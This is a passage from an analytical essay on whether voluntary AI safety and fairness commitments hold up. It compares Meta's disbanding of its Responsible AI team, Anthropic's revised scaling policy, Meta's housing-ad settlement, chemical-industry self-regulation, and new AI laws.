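Meta lost a point under the sixth commitment, on public reports, because the documentation for its Llama 3.3 model covered cybersecurity, child safety and weapons risks but not fairness and bias. In its summit statement, Meta had listed discrimination among the risks it considered for Llama 2, an earlier model. The omission may be a faint sign that the subject received less attention once the team had gone, but the Llama 2 discussion appeared in a long research paper and the later evidence comes from a short model card. Eight other companies lost the same point.

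The study shows one change after the break-up, an improvement in information sharing. In May 2024 Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which AI developers share information about risks, and this membership earned it two of its three points for information sharing. Meta had cited its public documents about Llama 2 in its summit statement as evidence on this commitment, but the researchers did not accept them because the promise was to share information beyond what was already public.

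### Meta's part in the elections accord

In February 2024, Meta and 26 other companies signed the AI elections accord. It contained eight commitments on deceptive AI content, including detecting and labelling it, educating voters and being open about progress. Meta signed three months after the break-up, so the break-up could not have weakened this promise. The accord is still a useful test of how Meta treated a new voluntary promise.

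The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed what the signatories reported over the following year. The companies had three opportunities to report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update for the accord's website that September, and the Brennan Center's own request in December. On average, their reports addressed only 66.4% of the commitments. Reviewers rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not met or not reported, and accepted the companies' claims without checking them.

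The review, like the White House study, therefore mainly measures disclosure. According to the review's appendix, the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 65.5% of the lowest ratings went to companies that had submitted no report. A company would do badly if it kept its promise without reporting it, and could do well by exaggerating its efforts.

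Meta answered Warner in June 2024, but it was not among the six companies that responded on all three occasions. Meta (2024) described in detail its labels and watermarks, its rules for political advertisers, and a network of nearly 100 fact-checking partners. But it did not say how many people engaged with its voter education efforts, which Warner had asked. He had also asked whether Meta would join a common database of harmful content, and Meta described its work with other companies without saying yes or no.

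The letter also shows that Meta was doing more than it believed it had promised. Meta described the White House pledge on watermarking as applying to "frontier models", but it was already marking images from its consumer AI feature. This suggests that the company did not simply abandon its commitments once the Responsible AI team had gone.

### Meta's safety work after the break-up

In December 2023 Meta announced Purple Llama, a collection of free safety tools for developers who build on its models. It came to include Llama Guard, which screens users' prompts and the model's responses. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for advancing AI safety research partly because of this work, and credited it under privacy for substantially enlarging its privacy teams. Both are evidence that Meta was still investing in parts of the seventh commitment at the end of 2024.

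Like Fairness Flow, the tools help only if other people choose to use them. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) directs developers to Llama Guard 3 and recommends safeguards, but leaves many decisions about best practice to the companies deploying the models. The new tools reach far more people outside Meta, but their release does not show that anyone inside the company gained the power to delay a launch.

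Meta also made and kept another voluntary promise. In May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and in early 2025 it published its Frontier AI Framework, shortly before the deadline set for a summit in Paris. Meta says the framework builds on "the processes and expertise" behind its earlier releases. The framework covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, and lists six catastrophic outcomes, including an AI system breaking into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish.

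*Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized Meta's framework for giving no details on risk assessment. It also voiced a suspicion that companies were rushing out such documents to look as if they were meeting the Seoul commitments. This criticism concerns how well Meta kept its promise, which a yes-or-no score would miss. The framework's choice of subjects matters more for the Responsible AI team's old field. Neither of the framework's two areas of catastrophic risk is bias or unequal treatment, so even a much more detailed framework would not have replaced the team's work.

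In its most recent staffing change, Meta was letting go of the Virtue AI specialists by early October 2026, having hired them in June, and blamed a clash of working styles. Virtue had already worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government's standards institute. Gold saw the departures as a sign that Meta was still shaping its approach to AI safety.

If these departures count as erosion, the hiring a few months earlier counts as a move in the other direction. After both changes, Meta may have had about as many safety specialists as it had in the spring. Both came almost three years after the break-up and involved different people in a different part of the company, so they are weak evidence about what happened in 2023. They were also compatible with the seventh commitment, which sets no minimum number of safety staff and does not require a company to explain why staff leave.

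## Do safety promises hold better when the law requires them?

Harris's case for regulation assumes that companies abandon safety work when it loses them users or slows them down and no law requires it. Microsoft closed an ethics team in March 2023 and Anthropic withdrew part of a published promise in February 2026, both under competitive pressure.

### Microsoft's ethics team and Anthropic's pledge

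Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules on AI, and a separate ethics and society team helped designers apply them. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. In a reorganisation in October 2022, Microsoft moved most of them elsewhere in the company, leaving about seven. On 6 March 2023, during company-wide layoffs of 10,000 people, Microsoft told the remaining members that it was eliminating the team, but it kept the Office of Responsible AI.

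Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting held after the October reorganisation. In it, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers "at a very high speed". One employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined. He also said the team was not going away but "evolving", with more of its work moving into product teams. The team no longer existed five months later. Meta gave a similar explanation when it broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, and Microsoft's example is a reason to check again, after a few months, on staff who are moved into product teams.

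Before the team closed, it warned that Microsoft's image generator could copy living artists' styles and suggested blocking prompts that named them. Employees said Microsoft launched the tool without that block. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the team's concerns, and that the number of people accountable for responsible AI had grown over six years. Platformer did not identify a public promise that Microsoft had broken, so the episode supports Harris's point about competition better than it supports the claim that voluntary commitments decay.

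Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set capability thresholds for its models and required stricter safeguards once a model crossed one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The original wording, as quoted by PC Gamer, was slightly softer, saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause when it took effect on 24 February 2026.

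Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the evidence was too weak to persuade others that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to build the safeguards that the most capable models would need. An executive also cited competition, telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

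The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds regular risk reports, outside review in some circumstances, and safety goals that Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Anthropic now discloses more, but it has withdrawn the promise that could have burdened it most. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported that many outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments. It seems more accurate to say that Anthropic eroded them, because it changed the wording before it reached the levels where it expected to be unable to comply.

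Anthropic kept another promise in the same policy. In May 2025 it activated its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, including software that screens users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic says the cost was reasonable. It therefore kept a promise it could afford and withdrew one that might have stopped its work. This fits Harris's argument if the argument is limited to costly measures. The policy is also easy to rewrite. By May 2026 Anthropic had issued eight versions, three of them after the February change, without needing a regulator's approval.

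### Housing advertisements at Meta

Meta offers a closer comparison, because the law required one part of its fairness work and left the rest to the company. On 21 June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and announced a settlement the same day. The department alleged that Meta let advertisers use race, sex and other protected characteristics to choose who saw housing ads, and that Meta's own algorithms also relied on them.

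Meta agreed to stop using one targeting tool for housing ads and to build a new delivery system by the end of the year. If the department found the system inadequate, the settlement would end and the lawsuit would go ahead. The fine was only $115,054, the legal maximum, so the pressure on Meta came from the lawsuit and the court's oversight.

Meta's Variance Reduction System compares each group's share of an ad's impressions (the number of times it appears to users) with that group's share of all ad impressions among the eligible audience over the previous 30 days. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between those shares. If men account for 50% of the eligible audience's impressions but only 40% of an ad's, and women account for the rest, the variance is 10%. The system reduces the variance by changing the advertiser's bids. For housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions,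 Meta had to keep the variance to 10% or less on 91.7% of ads by gender and on 81% by estimated race.

Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked Meta's figures every four months. Meta proposed and paid the firm, with the Justice Department's consent. The department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, lists five reports from June 2023 to October 2024, the last three from after Meta broke up the Responsible AI team. In one of the 2024 reports, Guidehouse verified that Meta had exceeded its targets. The work required by the settlement continued after the break-up, although the settlement did not protect the team itself.

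This does not show that Meta's other fairness work stopped, because Meta never disclosed what happened to it. Some voluntary work grew. Meta had extended the new system to ads for jobs and credit, which the settlement did not cover, and it planned to add ads for insurance and other financial products from January 2025, more than a year after the break-up.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the voluntary extension worked as well as the required version. The researchers ran a hair product ad that they expected Meta to show disproportionately to Black women, using different labels and three audiences. Without the system, 60–65% of the users who saw the ad were Black. Labelling it as a job or credit ad lowered that share to 55–60%, and labelling it as a housing ad lowered it to 43–44%. The researchers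 estimated that the correct share was 42%, so only the housing version came within the 10% limit.

The test was small, and the 42% estimate came from other ads labelled as housing, so it assumes that the required version works. If the correct share had been 50%, the job and credit versions would also have passed. The researchers used the lower figure because the names they uploaded matched real accounts at different rates for different groups. Whatever the correct share, the housing label changed delivery far more than the other labels did. The test is the best evidence from inside Meta that a legal duty produced a stronger safeguard than a voluntary one, though it rests on one ad.

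The same study found serious weaknesses in the legal duty. The settlement counts impressions, not people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. The settlement also gives small and large campaigns equal weight. In a sample of political ads, exempting the largest 19% would have left out 78.9% of all impressions, although the researchers did not show that Meta had done anything like this. In the researchers' own tests, the system reduced the average number of people an ad reached by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching them by 12.02%. Guidehouse relied on aggregate figures from Meta and ran no test ads.

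Meta's earlier settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, in 2019, worked less well. Meta agreed to changes, but a later outside audit still found demographic bias in its advertising tools. A binding rule can therefore fail even when the company complies, because its terms don't address the problem.

Court oversight of the new system was due to last until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. It is unclear whether Meta kept the system as strong afterwards. The Fair Housing Act still applied, so dropping the system would have risked another lawsuit, but outsiders would have found it harder to notice a gradual decline without a reviewer's reports.

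### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

None of these cases can show what a company would have done without its promise. That requires a comparison with similar companies that did not make the promise. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) makes this comparison in the American chemical industry. The industry's main trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, after the disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and other accidents had damaged every chemical company's reputation.

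The association required all members to adopt the programme, which contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify how far a company had to cut pollution. Members assessed their own progress, and the association did not require outside verification. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

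King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Federal law required the plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals, and the researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity. For every sector and year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, then measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below that level. This let them compare members' and non-members' progress without penalising companies for having large plants.

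When the programme began, members polluted more than non-members of similar size in the same sector, and they improved more slowly. This difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant in a stricter model, which could detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period. The results are therefore better read as evidence of no benefit than of harm. King and Lenox also cautioned that members might have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look worse. Over the same years the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so members could truthfully advertise progress to which the programme may have contributed nothing.

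King and Lenox's study does not compare voluntary rules with legal ones, though it is often useful to people arguing for regulation. Members and non-members faced the same environmental laws, so the study tests whether a promise without penalties adds anything to those laws. To show the effect of enforcement, King and Lenox used the example of the nuclear industry's own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It had twice given its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They suggested that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by well-informed outsiders.

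Responsible Care later adopted part of that remedy by making outside certification mandatory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Certification may have achieved so little because a certifier can tell outsiders how a company is doing but cannot close its plant. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which draws on King and Lenox's research, lists independent checks among the features of successful programmes, along with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. The two certification studies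 suggest that independent checks have little effect without such pressure.

Some evidence is more favourable to self-regulation. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants over the years before certification, and *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li and Khanna) lists it among the studies finding that self-regulation can improve performance. Accidents damage a company's own property and interrupt its production, so it has reasons to prevent them that it may not have for reducing pollution. By the same reasoning, an AI company may keep promises about security more readily than promises about bias, because a stolen model harms the company directly.

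### New laws and Meta's staffing

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers promises like Anthropic's. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, to follow it and to report critical safety incidents. Anthropic says voluntary policies such as its own helped to inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI models. But SB 53 had been in force for nearly two months when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. The law lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change, so a promise is enforceable only until the company revises it.

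SB 53 would not have required Meta to keep the Responsible AI team either. The law covers disasters, such as an AI system helping to kill more than 50 people, while the team worked mainly on unequal treatment.

The EU's AI Act has a wider reach. Since August 2025 it has required companies that provide general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, but signing it is voluntary. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, though the Act still applied to it. Joel Kaplan, whose policy staff had once been able to hold back Facebook's models, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

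The code comes closer than the Act to a rule about staffing. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to assign responsibility for severe risks and to give the people responsible enough staff, money and computing power. Meta could still have met those terms with a different team. The code's list of severe risks also centres on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control.

Article 41 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to have a compliance function that is independent of their operations and has enough authority and resources. This requirement applied to Facebook and Instagram from August 2023, less than three months before Meta broke up Responsible AI. It did not prevent the break-up, because a company can satisfy Article 41 with compliance officers who have nothing to do with fairness research. A legislature could protect a fairness team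 by law, but it would have to specify the team's subject and powers, and a company could still staff the team poorly.

Courts can also punish companies under older laws for what they say about themselves. In September 2026, a New Mexico jury found against Meta over 26 public statements made between 2010 and 2021 (Rijo, 2026, *Meta loses New Mexico Facebook trial as jury finds 43.9 million violations*). By October, Meta was setting money aside for a $25 billion penalty (Rijo, 2026, *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*). A month before the verdict, Meta had settled a case in which 29 states accused it of addicting and harming children. *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* (Deese, 2026) put the cost at up to $17.1 billion, in addition to changes to Facebook and Instagram.

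These sums give Meta a much stronger reason to be accurate than the $115,054 fine did. But all 26 statements predate its October 2023 assurance that it was investing in the Responsible AI team, and a general promise is harder to prove false than a statement of fact. Large penalties for deception may also encourage companies to promise less or use vaguer words. The verdict came at least five years after the statements, too late to change the decisions people had based on them.

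### What voluntary measures can do better

Speed is the clearest advantage of voluntary measures. Anthropic published its policy two years before California enacted SB 53, and it says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Blumenthal and Hawley still had no bill text when Harris testified, a year after they announced their framework.

Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different methods, use one approach across several countries, and pursue aims other than reducing their legal risk. The freedom to pursue other aims matters for a team like Responsible AI, whose work had narrowed as it turned towards compliance. A fairness researcher free to look for unfamiliar problems may find harms that no statute mentions yet. Experiments can also help legislators avoid some mistakes. Anthropic found that its capability thresholds were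 hard to apply, which is useful to anyone drafting a law around them and would have been worse to learn after a legislature had written them into law.

But the flexibility that allows experiments also lets companies end them. Wang and colleagues point out that measures needing coordinated action are less likely to succeed if they are voluntary, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge.

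Courts can strike down a law after it passes. California enacted both election-deepfake bills that Harris had helped write, and in August 2025 a federal judge, John Mendez, ruled against both. He found that one, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. He found that the other, which restricted the distribution of such content, violated the constitutional right to free speech. Meta's voluntary labels on AI-generated images did not depend on either law.

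State AI laws also face opposition in Washington. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on them from a budget bill, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Anthropic wrote two months later that safety had yet to gain "meaningful traction at the federal level".
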